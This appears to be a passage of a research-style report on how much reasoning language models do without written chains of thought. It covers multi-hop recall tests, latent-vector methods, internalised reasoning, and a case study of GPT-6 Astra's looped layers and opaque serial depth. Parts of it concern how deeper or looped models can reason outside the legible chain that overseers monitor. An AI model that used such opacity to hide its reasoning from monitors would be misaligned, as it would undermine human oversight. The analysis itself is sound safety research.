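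Some of the answers that models gave without written reasoning came from memory. The researchers took problems that a model had solved without reasoning in at least one of ten attempts, and changed one number in each. In English, the largest model still gave the old answer to 32% of them, although about a tenth of the changes had left the correct answer the same. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, it solved 81%. The test with changed numbers only counts matches with the old answer, so a model that gave a different wrong answer would pass.

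How much of a chain can be removed without changing the answer also depends on how wordy the model is. Nemotron-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its sentences and then kept writing. Averaged over all the cuts, it got 88% of the English school problems right, more than any other model in the comparison, but its latent reasoning score was only 0.11. Deleting most of its chain could leave the answer intact, but this would not show how much reasoning it can do without writing it down.

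### How far ahead of its text a model has computed

Cutting a chain forces a model to finish early, but researchers can also leave the chain intact and look for the answer in the model's activations as it writes. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict a model's final answer from its internal state at any token of the chain. They used 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B as released and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained on the same tasks.

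One task gives a row of digits and asks whether a particular digit appears an even or odd number of times. The models work through the row one digit at a time. When the smaller model had three, two or one digits left to count, the predictor gave the right answer a probability of 49%, 51% and 51%, which is about chance. Once the model had counted the last digit, the probability rose to 97%. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 51% to 94% at the same point. The predictor could therefore recover the answer from the activations only when one written step remained, which was to say whether the total was odd or even. In a task about paths through a graph, the answer likewise appeared only after the chain had traced a full path or cycle.

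On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the answer was often partly predictable from the first few tokens. When Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on questions where the predictor was confident within five tokens, it did so for 16.2% of the common-sense questions and none of the digit-counting ones, and its average accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

But on almost all the tasks, the early signal was less accurate than the answer the same model gave when told to reply immediately. The planning horizon therefore measures what a model has computed at some point in its chain, which may be much less than it could compute if it had to. In the digit task, the last uncounted digit was in the prompt from the start, but a model about to write the next count doesn't need to work out the one after it. A horizon of one step therefore doesn't mean that the model can do only one step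 per pass.

### Deleting the steps during training

Training can teach a model to answer without the reasoning steps it used to write. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, did this with multiplication. To multiply 12 by 34, a model first learns to write the partial products, 48 and 360, and then the answer, 408. The digits of each number are written in reverse order, so the chain is "8 4 + 0 6 3" and the answer is "8 0 4". The researchers then deleted the chain's first token from the training examples, continued training, deleted the next token, and so on until the model went straight from question to answer. In the full experiments, they removed eight tokens in each round of training.

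| Task and model | Writes the chain | Chain deleted in training | Never trained on a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| School mathematics, GPT-2 Small | 41% | 30% | 13% |
| School mathematics, Mistral 7B | 68% | 51% | 38% |
| School mathematics, Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 31% | 28% |

GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, and the chain for multiplying two nine-digit numbers is 246 tokens long. The product has up to 18 digits, and the model still runs about 18 forward passes to write them, so one pass did not replace 246 steps. The model writes the lowest digit first and can use the digits it has already written. The partial products don't depend on one another, so the model can also compute them in parallel.

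With 11-digit numbers, the model could absorb only part of the chain. At one stage of the deletions, it was over 70% accurate and four times as fast as with the full chain. The longest chain that a model absorbs depends partly on how training goes, as with the star graphs, so a failure does not always mean that the model has too few layers. Training collapsed when the researchers removed 16 tokens per round instead of eight, or deleted from the end of the chain instead of the beginning. On nine-digit multiplication, one run succeeded and another failed, though they differed only in their random starting point.

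In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied what a model learns when its written steps are removed. The main task was to add up to 25 numbers and give the remainder after dividing by *n*, with one written step per number. Transformers trained only on final answers failed to learn the task, while those trained to write the steps learned it easily. Gradually deleting the steps often produced models that answered without them at near-perfect accuracy, including some with only one layer.

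A one-layer model can't do 25 steps in order, so it did not learn to do the deleted steps one after another internally. Among models with the same number of parameters, wider layers helped more than additional layers, and 25-layer models did poorly. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought (2026)* describes a similar theoretical result. In its task, the written chain multiplies the inputs in pairs, then multiplies the resulting products in pairs, and repeats until one product remains. After training with deleted steps, the model computes one whole round of products in each layer, so 64 inputs take six layers instead of 63 written products.

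Counters with a prime *n*, such as 11 and 13, were harder to absorb than those with *n* = 14, 15 or 16. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that a model can split a counter of 15 into one of 3 and one of 5, which together have only eight values to track, and they prove that such compact solutions exist. This can't be the full explanation, because 16 can't be split this way and was still among the easier counters.

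The absorbed procedure, like the parallel solutions to the light-switch problem, did poorly on unusual totals. Accuracy on them fell as the researchers removed more steps, even where it stayed high on ordinary inputs. Models that wrote out the steps lost little or no accuracy on the unusual inputs. A count of replaced steps measured on familiar inputs may therefore be too high for unfamiliar ones.

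A model can learn to skip steps without having them deleted one at a time. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a transformer on chains of all lengths at once, with a hint in each example for how long the output should be, and it learned both to answer directly and to write the full chain. *Masked Self-Distillation* (2026) applies the idea to models that write much longer reasoning. One copy of the model sees the whole chain, a second copy sees only the opening part, and training pushes the second copy to make the same predictions as the first.

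### Vectors in place of written steps

Latent-reasoning models shorten the text in another way, by feeding an internal state back to the first layer in place of a token. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought", which feeds back the last layer's output, a list of numbers called a vector. *CODI* (2025) does the same but trains one model as both teacher and student. The teacher writes out its reasoning, the student uses vectors, and training pushes the student's internal state at a key token towards the teacher's.

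*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) describes Coconut's training as a series of stages, each of which replaces one written step with one vector, so the nominal rate is one vector per step. In use, however, both methods run a fixed number of vectors for every problem in a dataset, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe used six. Their school mathematics problems have between one and eight written steps, so the actual rate ranged from six vectors per step down to 0.75.

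Neither method tests a single forward pass. Each vector is the output of one pass, so six vectors and an answer take at least seven passes in a row. For GPT-2 Small, that is 84 layers computed in sequence, compared with 12 for an immediate answer. Writing the steps still takes far more computation. On school mathematics, the model that wrote its steps used 31 output tokens per problem, while Coconut used about 9, counting each vector as one token.

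Adding vectors does not reliably add reasoning steps. In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that Coconut's accuracy on school mathematics generally rose from one vector to four, then collapsed to 12.5% with five. In the failed models, the vectors had become nearly identical and mostly encoded numbers, with little information about whether to add or multiply them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's Coconut models used six vectors and didn't collapse, so the problem may depend on the details of training.

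Wei and colleagues improved Coconut by training a second network to reconstruct one written equation from each vector, then removing that network after training. This design set the rate at one vector per step. With GPT-2, Coconut's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 44.8%, slightly above the 42.7% of a model that wrote its steps. A model trained only to answer immediately got 19.1%.

### Whether the models need their vectors

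A vector can replace a written step only if the model uses it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether models use their vectors by stopping the vector phase after zero to five vectors and comparing the answer with the one the model gave after all six. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with both methods. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no vectors. Models that wrote their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of it to settle on an answer. On school mathematics, every model needed at least some of its vectors.

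Coconut's results on one of the logic sets had been evidence in its favour. GPT-2 Small scored 98.0% on the set with Coconut, 76.0% when trained to answer immediately and 74.2% when writing out its steps. Hao and colleagues had explained results like this by saying that a vector can hold several possible next steps, so the model can search them all at once. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suspected that training explained the gap, since Coconut's training includes written solutions and that of the model that answers immediately does not.

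They therefore trained models that could answer in all three ways with the same weights, and the advantage disappeared. On the logic puzzles, Coconut did equally well with its vectors and with immediate answers, and CODI's results differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. On school mathematics, the vectors did between 5.9 points better and 2.4 points worse than immediate answers, and written reasoning beat the vectors by 3.5 to 29.3 points. A model trained only to answer after six vectors does worse without them, but one also trained to answer immediately does about as well without them in most cases. These results don't show whether the models search while they read the prompt, before any vector exists.

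### What the vectors hold

When models do need their vectors, the contents often resemble the written solution. Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each vector into the ten tokens it most resembled and searched backwards from the answer for every number in a correct chain of equations. Depending on the model, they found a complete chain in 65% to 93% of the mathematics problems the model got right, and less often in those it got wrong.

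In one problem, a person solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the model must give the total time. The 30 minutes for crosswords appeared in one vector, the 40 for sudokus three vectors later, and the total of 70 two vectors after that. The model used about two vectors per equation, even though it could have worked out the 30 and the 40 at the same time.

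This pattern doesn't hold on longer problems. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained three-layer CODI models on a task in which each step multiplies the current number by a new input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. With two or three steps, they could read every intermediate number from the six vectors. Blocking attention from the answer position to the vectors and the markers around them cut accuracy on the two-step task to 3.8%. With four or more steps, they could read only the last one or two intermediate numbers. Six vectors were enough to give each step its own on problems of up to six steps, but the models didn't use them that way.

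Liang and Pan's explanation is that this arithmetic discards information. Suppose the current number is either 7 or 32 and the next input is 2. The results are 15 and 65, and 65 leaves a remainder of 15 after division by 50, so the model no longer needs to know which number it had. After enough steps like this, the last few inputs nearly determine the answer, and the model can skip the early ones. With a prime modulus such as 53, two different numbers stay different unless the next input is 0, so the early inputs still matter. These problems most require working step by step, but the models did so least on them. In the tests with prime moduli, accuracy dropped and the intermediate numbers became hard or impossible to read.

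Some vectors also affect the answer more than others. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced one vector at a time with zeros and counted how often the final answer changed. On school mathematics, this changed 10% to 20% of answers or more in several models, depending on the vector's position. Altering a step in a written chain mainly affected the next step, whereas an early vector often influenced the last one directly, skipping those in between. Because the six vectors are not interchangeable, dividing the number of written steps by six gives an average that may not describe any of them.

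### The fewest tokens a problem needs

Sentences, equations and vectors all vary in size, so tokens might seem a better unit. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) define a question's token complexity as the number of tokens such that the model answers correctly if its output is at least that long and wrongly if it is shorter. They estimated it by giving models 31 instructions, such as "be concise", "only use numbers or equations" or a word limit. On one competition problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a threshold of about 53 tokens, and the results for 29 of the 31 instructions were consistent with it.

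Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, the best length threshold for each question correctly sorted 90% to 97% of the outcomes. These figures are less impressive because the researchers chose each threshold to fit the same 31 outcomes. A question that a model always gets right, or always gets wrong, also fits perfectly whatever the length of its answers. Still, the main pattern held across instructions that produced very different text, including reasoning in Chinese, and accuracy depended much more on length than on style.

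These minimums are far below what models normally write, and they differ between models:

| Model | School mathematics: usual length | School mathematics: estimated minimum | Competition mathematics: usual length | Competition mathematics: estimated minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 266 | 24 | 635 | 172 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200 | 18 | 373 | 105 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 212 | 42 | 373 | 143 |
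| Llama 3.3 70B | 195 | 27 | 549 | 93 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku got 97% and 95% of the school problems right, but Haiku needed more than twice as many tokens. One explanation is that Sonnet does more work between written tokens, which is the ability that step counts are meant to measure. The averages leave out questions a model never solved, so a model that fails the hardest problems can look more efficient than it is. This may partly explain why Llama has the lowest average for competition problems.

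If a new model answers one of the school problems immediately, the number of tokens it replaces depends on whose reasoning we count. It replaces about 42 tokens if we count Haiku's shortest successful chains, about 18 if we count Sonnet's, and 266 if we count GPT-4o's usual reasoning. We can't use the new model's own minimum, because a model that needs no chain has a minimum barely longer than the answer. The count therefore needs a reference model and a rule for how briefly that model should write. Models from different companies also split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

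A minimum that holds for every model would avoid the choice. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) proves such minimums, but for an idealised model in which each new token can receive only a fixed amount of information through attention. The number of tokens this model must write grows in proportion to *n* when it decides whether a row of *n* ones and zeros contains more ones than zeros, and in proportion to the number of links when it decides whether two points in a graph connect. An ordinary transformer has no such fixed limit and can count the ones in a row of moderate length as it counts flips of a light switch, so its minimum for the first problem may be zero.

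## One model, several counts: GPT-6 Astra

The counts in the earlier sections come from many models, so two counts may differ because of the models or the tests. GPT-6 Astra allows a cleaner comparison. OpenAI released it on September 3, 2026, and that month several testers measured what it can do without written reasoning, using chains of recalled facts, tables, number puzzles and competition mathematics. Depending on the test, it can do about four lookups, at least ten lookups, or half an hour of a person's work.

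### Chains of recalled facts

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Rohan Subramani compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on 24 prompts that he wrote. He told both models to give the answer as their first token. He ran 22 of the prompts 20 times per model and the other two 50 times, for a total of 540 replies from each model. OpenAI's usage data listed no reasoning tokens for any reply. Astra also got some of the hardest questions wrong, which would be surprising if it had been using hidden reasoning.

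Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when at least one hop needs a fairly rare fact, and Sol's at two to three. These estimates are rules of thumb, not tied to a fixed success rate, and he warns that the hop labels on his charts may be one too low.

One of his questions comes in four versions. He left the worked answers out of the forum post to keep models from training on them, so only the structure is described here. The longest version starts from a very famous person. Three lookups lead from that person through two places to a third, and a fourth leads from the third place to a surname. The model then counts the letters in the surname, and a fifth lookup finds the entry with that number in a well-known numbered list. Each shorter version names the next place in the chain, so the model starts one lookup later.

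| Question starts from | Lookups | Replies per model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 95% interval for Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 5 | 20 | 0% | 20% | 8–42% |
| The first place | 4 | 50 | 4% | 62% | 48–74% |
| The second place | 3 | 50 | 0% | 70% | 56–81% |
| The third place | 2 | 20 | 30% | 100% | 84–100% |

The intervals in the last column show how far luck could have moved each score. The difference between 62% and 70% is four answers out of 50, which luck could easily produce. The gaps at the top and bottom of the table are too large to be luck. But all the replies in a row answer the same question, so the intervals don't show how Astra would do on other questions of the same length.

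At a success rate of 0.5, Astra's N on this question is 4, or 5 if counting the letters is treated as a step too. N falls to 3 at a success rate of 0.7 and to 2 at 0.9. Sol's success rate is below 0.5 even on the shortest version.

Unreliable recall can't easily explain the drop from 62% to 20%. The longest version adds only one lookup, about a very famous person. If errors in separate steps were independent, the drop would mean that Astra got that lookup right only about a third of the time. But Astra can recall the rarer facts later in the chain, so it can surely recall this one. The chain is probably close to the longest that Astra can follow from memory. Some of the 20% may be luck, because most surnames have four to nine letters, and guessing among those lengths would be right about one time in six.

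Another pair of prompts gives a higher count. Both end by identifying a well-known person from the first few letters of a word. The shorter prompt takes about two lookups and the longer one about four. Astra got all 20 replies right on each, while Sol got 0% right on the shorter prompt and 5% on the longer one. Astra scored only 62% on a different chain of four lookups. The early links in the longer prompt's chain are common associations that often appear together in text, so Astra may have jumped from the first to the last without the facts in between.

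Subramani chose the prompts in his table because he found them instructive, and Sol did badly on all of them, so the gap between the models is probably smaller over the full set. Astra failed all 20 attempts at a puzzle where it had to decode a message using another coded message and its solution as an example.

### Tables, puzzles and filler

Astra did far better when the prompt contained the facts. Without written reasoning, it correctly answered all 1,000 problems that required following a chain of entries through a table, with chains of up to ten hops. Its N on this task is therefore at least 10 at any success rate, and could be higher because the test had no longer chains. Astra may have joined several hops in parallel, as with Greenblatt's lookup tables.

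In the same round of tests, Astra failed most sudoku, KenKen and hash-function problems when it had to answer at once. It solved 31% of 534 sudoku problems and 15% of 219 KenKen problems, in which groups of cells must also reach a given total. It solved 20% of 1,500 problems about hash functions, which scramble their input through a fixed series of operations. Sudoku and KenKen often require a person to rule out one number before ruling out the next, and the operations in a hash function are hard to combine. These sets have no chain length that a tester can increase one step at a time, so they don't yield an N. They do show that a perfect score on ten-hop lookups is a poor guide to performance on other problems that people solve in many steps.

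Filler tokens, which give a model more positions to compute on, helped Astra as they had helped Claude Opus 4.5. Astra got 77% of 897 competition mathematics problems right with no filler. The gain depended on the length of the count after the problem:

| Count after the problem | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score, percentage points | +2.1 | +6.5 | +9.5 | +12.4 | +11.6 |

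On the hash problems, filler that counted to 1,000 added 4.5 points. On one set of numerical questions about strategic scheming, filler that counted to 10 lowered the score by 14 points. Since filler adds no layers, the gain in mathematics suggests that Astra is partly limited there by how much it can compute in parallel, and a step count measured without filler understates what it can do in a longer prompt.

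Another comparison uses randomly generated arithmetic problems, which set the values of a few variables, change them line by line, and ask for one final value. The longest problems that Astra solved half the time were about four times as long as Sol's and seven times as long as GPT-4's. But on long problems with a single variable, Astra seemed able to predict the result without doing every step, because multiplication and division make some results much more likely than others. Every model did worse on versions that removed this shortcut by using only swaps, or only addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation, but Astra still led the others by a factor of about three.

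### Half an hour of mathematics

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated Astra's time horizon on competition mathematics problems. The time horizon is how long people take on problems that the model solves half the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, without written reasoning, Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, almost nine times Sol's 3.6 minutes. AISI had little time for its tests and warned that contamination may have inflated the estimate, because Astra may have seen some of the problems or their solutions in training.

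OpenAI saw the same change in its own tests. When it prevented Astra from reasoning, the model could still do many more tasks than earlier models, including tasks that call for an immediate number, where a model can't move its working into the reply or a tool. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer users a setting that turns Astra's reasoning off, so outside testers such as Subramani have to suppress it with instructions.

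The measure in human minutes doesn't apply to chains of facts. Subramani estimates that a person who knew all the facts could answer any of his non-puzzle questions in under two minutes, yet there are some that Astra gets wrong more often than not. A person solving a competition problem spends much of the half hour on slow arithmetic, writing and failed approaches. A model that recognises the type of problem can skip the failed approaches and do some of the arithmetic in parallel.

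### Depth between readable tokens

AISI's figure is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI has said about Astra's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest serial computation an architecture allows without a readable intermediate step. To calculate it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent the whole computation, from prompt to final answer, as a network of simple operations that each take one or two numbers. They mark the points a person could read, such as the prompt and every written token. The depth is the length of the longest path between two marked points that doesn't pass through another, in the shallowest network that computes the same result. They limit the network's size because otherwise a huge table of every possible input and answer would count as shallow.

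Their small example is a neural network with one input, two layers of four units and one output. The first layer takes two steps, multiplying the input and then applying a simple function. The second layer takes four, because each unit multiplies four numbers at once, adds the products in pairs, adds the two sums and applies the function. The output takes three, one for multiplying and two for adding. The depth is therefore nine, although the network contains many more operations.

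Researchers usually can't find the shallowest version of a large model, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds on its depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 steps for the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, to 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps to the bound for the smallest model and 20 for the largest.

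Sheffield and colleagues, of Redwood Research, use a similar definition with more specific rules on which tokens count as readable. They chose fairly permissive rules, under which a written token still counts even if normal training has made the reasoning illegible. They also give an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer:

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ of the width + log₂ of the text length + 17)

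with both logarithms rounded up. For a model with 60 layers, internal states of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82, and the depth is 4,920. Running the same layers twice before each token doubles it to 9,840.

Looped transformers pass their input through the same layers more than once. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, cites Nanbeige 4.2, a 3-billion-parameter model that runs its input through the same 22 layers twice. It computes like a 44-layer model but takes up no more memory than a 22-layer one. Its developers found that further passes brought hardly any gain and made training much slower and more expensive.

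In early September, The Information reported that Astra uses this design. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, describes OpenAI's response. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several other researchers criticised the report as alarmist and said that OpenAI had limited its use of looped layers to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki also promised more details, and wrote on X that the depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Arike (2026) quotes his statement in full in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*.

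These statements confirm some looping and give a ratio, but they don't give the number of loops, the share of the layers that repeat, or a depth for either model. Arike guesses three or four loops. Pachocki didn't say whether his ratio covers the computation for one token or for a whole answer. Both have the same depth in an ordinary transformer. In some looped designs, however, the early loops for one token can read what the late loops for the previous token stored. The depth then grows with every token the model writes, even if it runs only a few loops for each.

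A factor of two is also a large change by past standards. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that doubling depth through looping would equal years of growth at the usual pace. Doubling depth may be enough to explain the increase in hops. If each lookup takes a fixed number of layers, a model twice as deep can follow a chain twice as long, and going from two or three hops to four or five is a little under double. But Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, not Sol, so the difference in depth between Astra and Sol is unknown.

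Subramani's harder question was how a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 could solve problems that take people half an hour. The parallel methods for shuffles and pointers partly answer it, because each added layer can double the number of written steps replaced. A modestly deeper model could then solve problems that take people much longer. This works only for problems that a model can split into parts and solve by combining the results, and nobody has measured how much of competition mathematics is like that.

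### Contamination, better training or looped layers

Subramani first suspected contamination, so he wrote new questions. Astra's lead on them convinced him that leaked test problems were not the main cause. But his evidence applies to chains of facts, and competition problems are public and widely discussed, so AISI's 30.9 minutes could still be too high even if Astra's advantage on new questions is real. The random arithmetic problems also point to a real gain, since no one could have memorised their answers.

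OpenAI's explanation is general ability. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that models become much smarter, even when they don't reason in words, with better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Subramani objects that general ability explains nothing without a mechanism that allows more retrievals and operations in one pass.

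More reliable recall could be part of such a mechanism. A model that gets each of five lookups right 80% of the time, independently, will answer a five-lookup question correctly about 33% of the time. At 95% per lookup, it will be right about 77% of the time, with no extra depth. Greenblatt's scores suggest that something like this has happened before, since two-hop accuracy rose greatly between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro while open-weight models became only slightly deeper. Better recall may explain how Astra passed Sol, but it can't explain why one easy extra lookup cut Astra's score from 62% to 20%.

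Subramani leans towards the looped layers. A loop gives a model a second chance to use facts stored in its early layers. A model that runs 30 layers twice goes through layer 20 twice, whereas an ordinary 60-layer model, with the same total depth, goes through it only once. Looping could therefore remove the need for the second copy of each fact that small transformers seemed to require, although it was not always enough by itself in the small-scale experiments.

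He also suggests that a loop passes back much more information than a written token can. This is true, but an ordinary deeper model passes just as much from one layer to the next, so this difference doesn't explain why looping would beat depth. The advantage in recall also fits Astra's results on the chains of facts better than its large lead on the random arithmetic, which needs almost no recall.

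Raschka considers looping a minor change and argues that a larger model would have much the same effect. On that view, looping and general ability are largely compatible explanations, because OpenAI may have used loops to get the ability of a bigger model without having to store a bigger model.

OpenAI has published one piece of evidence on the cause, but it concerns a related ability. Astra is much better than Sol at controlling the form of its written reasoning, for example when told to reason in alternating capitals. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture did not cause this improvement, and found that it went along with the increase in no-CoT ability. Control also grew during reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards successful answers. If no-CoT ability grew in that stage too, architecture can't be the whole explanation, because it stays fixed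 throughout training. The two abilities could still have different causes, and looped layers might have allowed the training to work so well.

Sheffield and colleagues also consider the cause unclear. They conclude that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of why Astra's written reasoning reveals less. For the chains of facts, a combination of firmer recall and looped layers fits the evidence best, and contamination fits it worst. For the mathematics, all three explanations remain possible.

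To separate the effect of looping, only OpenAI could run Astra's tests with different numbers of loops or compare it with an unlooped model of the same size and training. Greenblatt, whom Arike quotes, is also worried that the number of loops could be changed. Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra had a "dial" for loops that OpenAI has set low and could easily turn up. Huginn, the deepest looped model Arike describes, trained with up to 32 loops and could use 64 in testing. If Astra's loops can be extended in the same way, the four or five hops that Subramani found apply to only one setting, and OpenAI could raise that number without training a new model.

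## Whether a step in one case equals a step in another

GPT-6 Astra can chain about four recalled facts in one pass, while a 12-layer Pythia model can track about a hundred shuffles. These step counts aren't comparable, because the tests count different things under different rules. Treating the steps as equal would wrongly imply that the small model can reason 25 times as far as one of the strongest models of 2026.

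### Six counts side by side

The table gives one count from each kind of test. For the three tests of recalled facts, researchers published accuracies without a threshold, so those rows use a 50% success rate as the threshold.

| Test and model | One step | Where the information is | Success required | Shortcuts the test tries to exclude | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-fact questions, GPT-4o | One lookup | Weights | 50% | Documents that mention both ends of the question; guessing from its wording | 2 through a country, 1 through a year |
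| Chained facts, Gemini 3 Pro with filler | One lookup | Weights | 50% | Common answers; facts that often appear together | 2 |
| Star graphs, GPT-5.4 with three examples | One node on the branch | Prompt | Better than guessing on at least one of five settings | Memory; guessing; cues near the source | 7 |
| Shuffles, fine-tuned Pythia-160M | One shuffle | Prompt | Nearly 100% | Memory; guessing | About 100 |
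| Counting digits, Qwen3-32B | One written count | Prompt and the chain so far | A predictor gives the right answer a probability above 90% | Guessing | 1 |
| Chained facts, GPT-6 Astra | One lookup | Weights | 50% | Leaked questions | 4 |

Some of the spread comes from the different thresholds. Gemini 3 Pro answered 34% of three-hop questions correctly, while always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. That result would almost certainly pass under the rule Xu and colleagues used for star graphs, which would raise the model's count from two to three. Under a 50% rule, GPT-5.4's count on graphs with ten branches would fall from seven to five. The two rows differ by five steps as published, but would differ by three or four under a shared rule.

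Where the model gets the information matters more. Claude Opus 4.5 could follow four hops through tables in its prompt more than 75% of the time, but it was near chance on four hops from memory. For that model, a hop through a table is a smaller step than a hop from memory.

Unlike the other rows, the digit-counting row measures how much Xu, Yu and colleagues could predict from a model's activations partway through its chain. Its count of one therefore isn't on the same scale as theirs, even though its unit, one line of working, looks the most natural.

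None of the six tests rules out parallel computation by design. Little of the work can be done in parallel when the steps are recalled facts, but much of it can when they are shuffles, and Li, Guo and Andreas found signs that their models computed shuffles this way.

### Unequal steps within one test

A common unit would require steps to be equal at least within a single test, and on chained facts they aren't. Adding a third hop cut Gemini 3 Pro's score from 60% to 34%, a factor of about 0.57. The same factor for a fourth hop would have given about 19%, but the actual score was near chance, at about 5% or less, roughly a seventh of the three-hop score.

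If Gemini 3 Pro recalls single facts about as reliably as Opus 4.5, which got 99.7% of them right, the second hop multiplied its score by about 0.6, similar to the effect of the third hop. The fourth hop reduced the score by a much larger factor. A hop count doesn't show this difference because each hop adds one to the count.

The choice of facts also changes the count. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% on two-hop questions about ordinary facts and 52% on those about more familiar ones, so at a 50% threshold its count is one hop for ordinary facts and two for familiar ones. The two counts differ only if the threshold is between 31% and 52%. Gemini 3 Pro's count is two on both sets, so it leads Opus 4 on ordinary facts and ties with it on familiar ones.

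Simple addition shows the same problem. In *Time-for-Accuracy*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to add 4, 8, 16 or 32 whole numbers between −9 and 9, with 500 problems of each length. The written solution gives one running total per line. When the model had to answer immediately, it got 34.4% of the sums right with 4 numbers, 8.2% with 8, 3.8% with 16 and 1.2% with 32.

Wang and colleagues also gave the model the opening lines of its own correct working and did not let it write any more. When it was adding eight numbers and had the first four totals, it had four lines left to replace, the same as when it added four numbers with no help. It got 17.5% of these longer sums right, about half its score on the short ones. The comparison should have favoured the longer sums, because for these they kept only problems that the model had solved with full working.

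Four lines of working from the start of a sum require less computation than four from the middle, partly because the first line only adds the first number to zero. The first four lines therefore contain three real additions instead of four. In the middle of a sum, the model also has to find its place in a longer prompt. So the amount of computation per line can vary even when every line looks the same and adds a one-digit number.

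### Arguments over a common unit

Holding the test fixed removes most of these difficulties. On Greenblatt's two-hop questions, GPT-4 scored 9.7% and Gemini 3 Pro, with filler, scored 60%. Both models were tested on the same hops, so their scores can be compared however much reasoning a hop represents. Within a fixed family of tasks, counts can rank models and show a trend over time without conversion between families.

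There is also reason to expect a fixed conversion rate between kinds of steps, because all the serial work in a standard transformer uses the same layers. Suppose recalling a fact takes three layers and moving along a graph takes two. A model with more layers could do more of both, and in every model two recalled facts would take as many layers as three moves. Researchers could then measure how many steps of one kind a model can do and calculate the number for the other.

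If a constant rate converts steps in one family of problems into steps in another, the ratio between two models' counts must be the same in both families. Subramani put Astra at four to five hops and Sol at two to three, a ratio of about 1.8 between the midpoints. On randomly generated arithmetic, the longest problems that Astra solved half the time were about four times as long as Sol's. That factor falls to about three on versions without an obvious shortcut. On competition mathematics, the UK AI Security Institute's estimates of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol differ by a factor of 8.6, though contamination may have inflated this figure. Even with the lower arithmetic factor, a constant rate can't explain the difference between 1.8 and three.

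The results of this test could still fit a conversion that isn't constant. On problems that a model can solve by combining neighbouring steps, each extra round doubles the length it can handle, while on chained facts each extra round adds one hop. Two more hops would then correspond to problems four times as long, which is roughly what happened on the arithmetic. But two models are far too few to establish this relationship, and the hop estimates are rules of thumb. A fair test would run perhaps a dozen models on both kinds of problem, with the same threshold and the same amount of filler.

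None of the researchers cited in the table has shown a conversion rate between families, and Wang and colleagues don't claim one even within the family they study. They write the serial computation that a chain allows as *t* = *cT*, where *T* is the number of lines the test permits, and state that the constant *c* is "not identified". Their conclusions require only that more lines allow more computation.

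Theory suggests that for some tasks there is no such constant. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* sorts updates to a program's variables into four kinds: setting a value once, overwriting it, changing it based on its current value (as in adding 5), and replacing it with the value of another variable. The classification uses a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which shows that any process with finitely many states breaks down into a few kinds of basic factor, loosely as a whole number breaks down into primes.

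The paper gives a sufficient number of layers for an idealised transformer to handle some of these factors. One layer is enough to track a value that the program overwrites, and eight are enough to keep a running total modulo a prime. To handle a process built from several such factors, one can stack the blocks for each factor and add up their layers.

That is close to a conversion rate between kinds of step, but the number of layers depends on which kinds of update the task combines and hardly at all on how many there are, so it is the same for ten updates as for ten thousand. Rearrangements of five objects are an exception, because they probably need more layers as the sequence grows. The eight-layer figure comes from a construction, so one with fewer layers may exist, and a trained model may use neither.

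### Three possible repairs

#### A profile of counts

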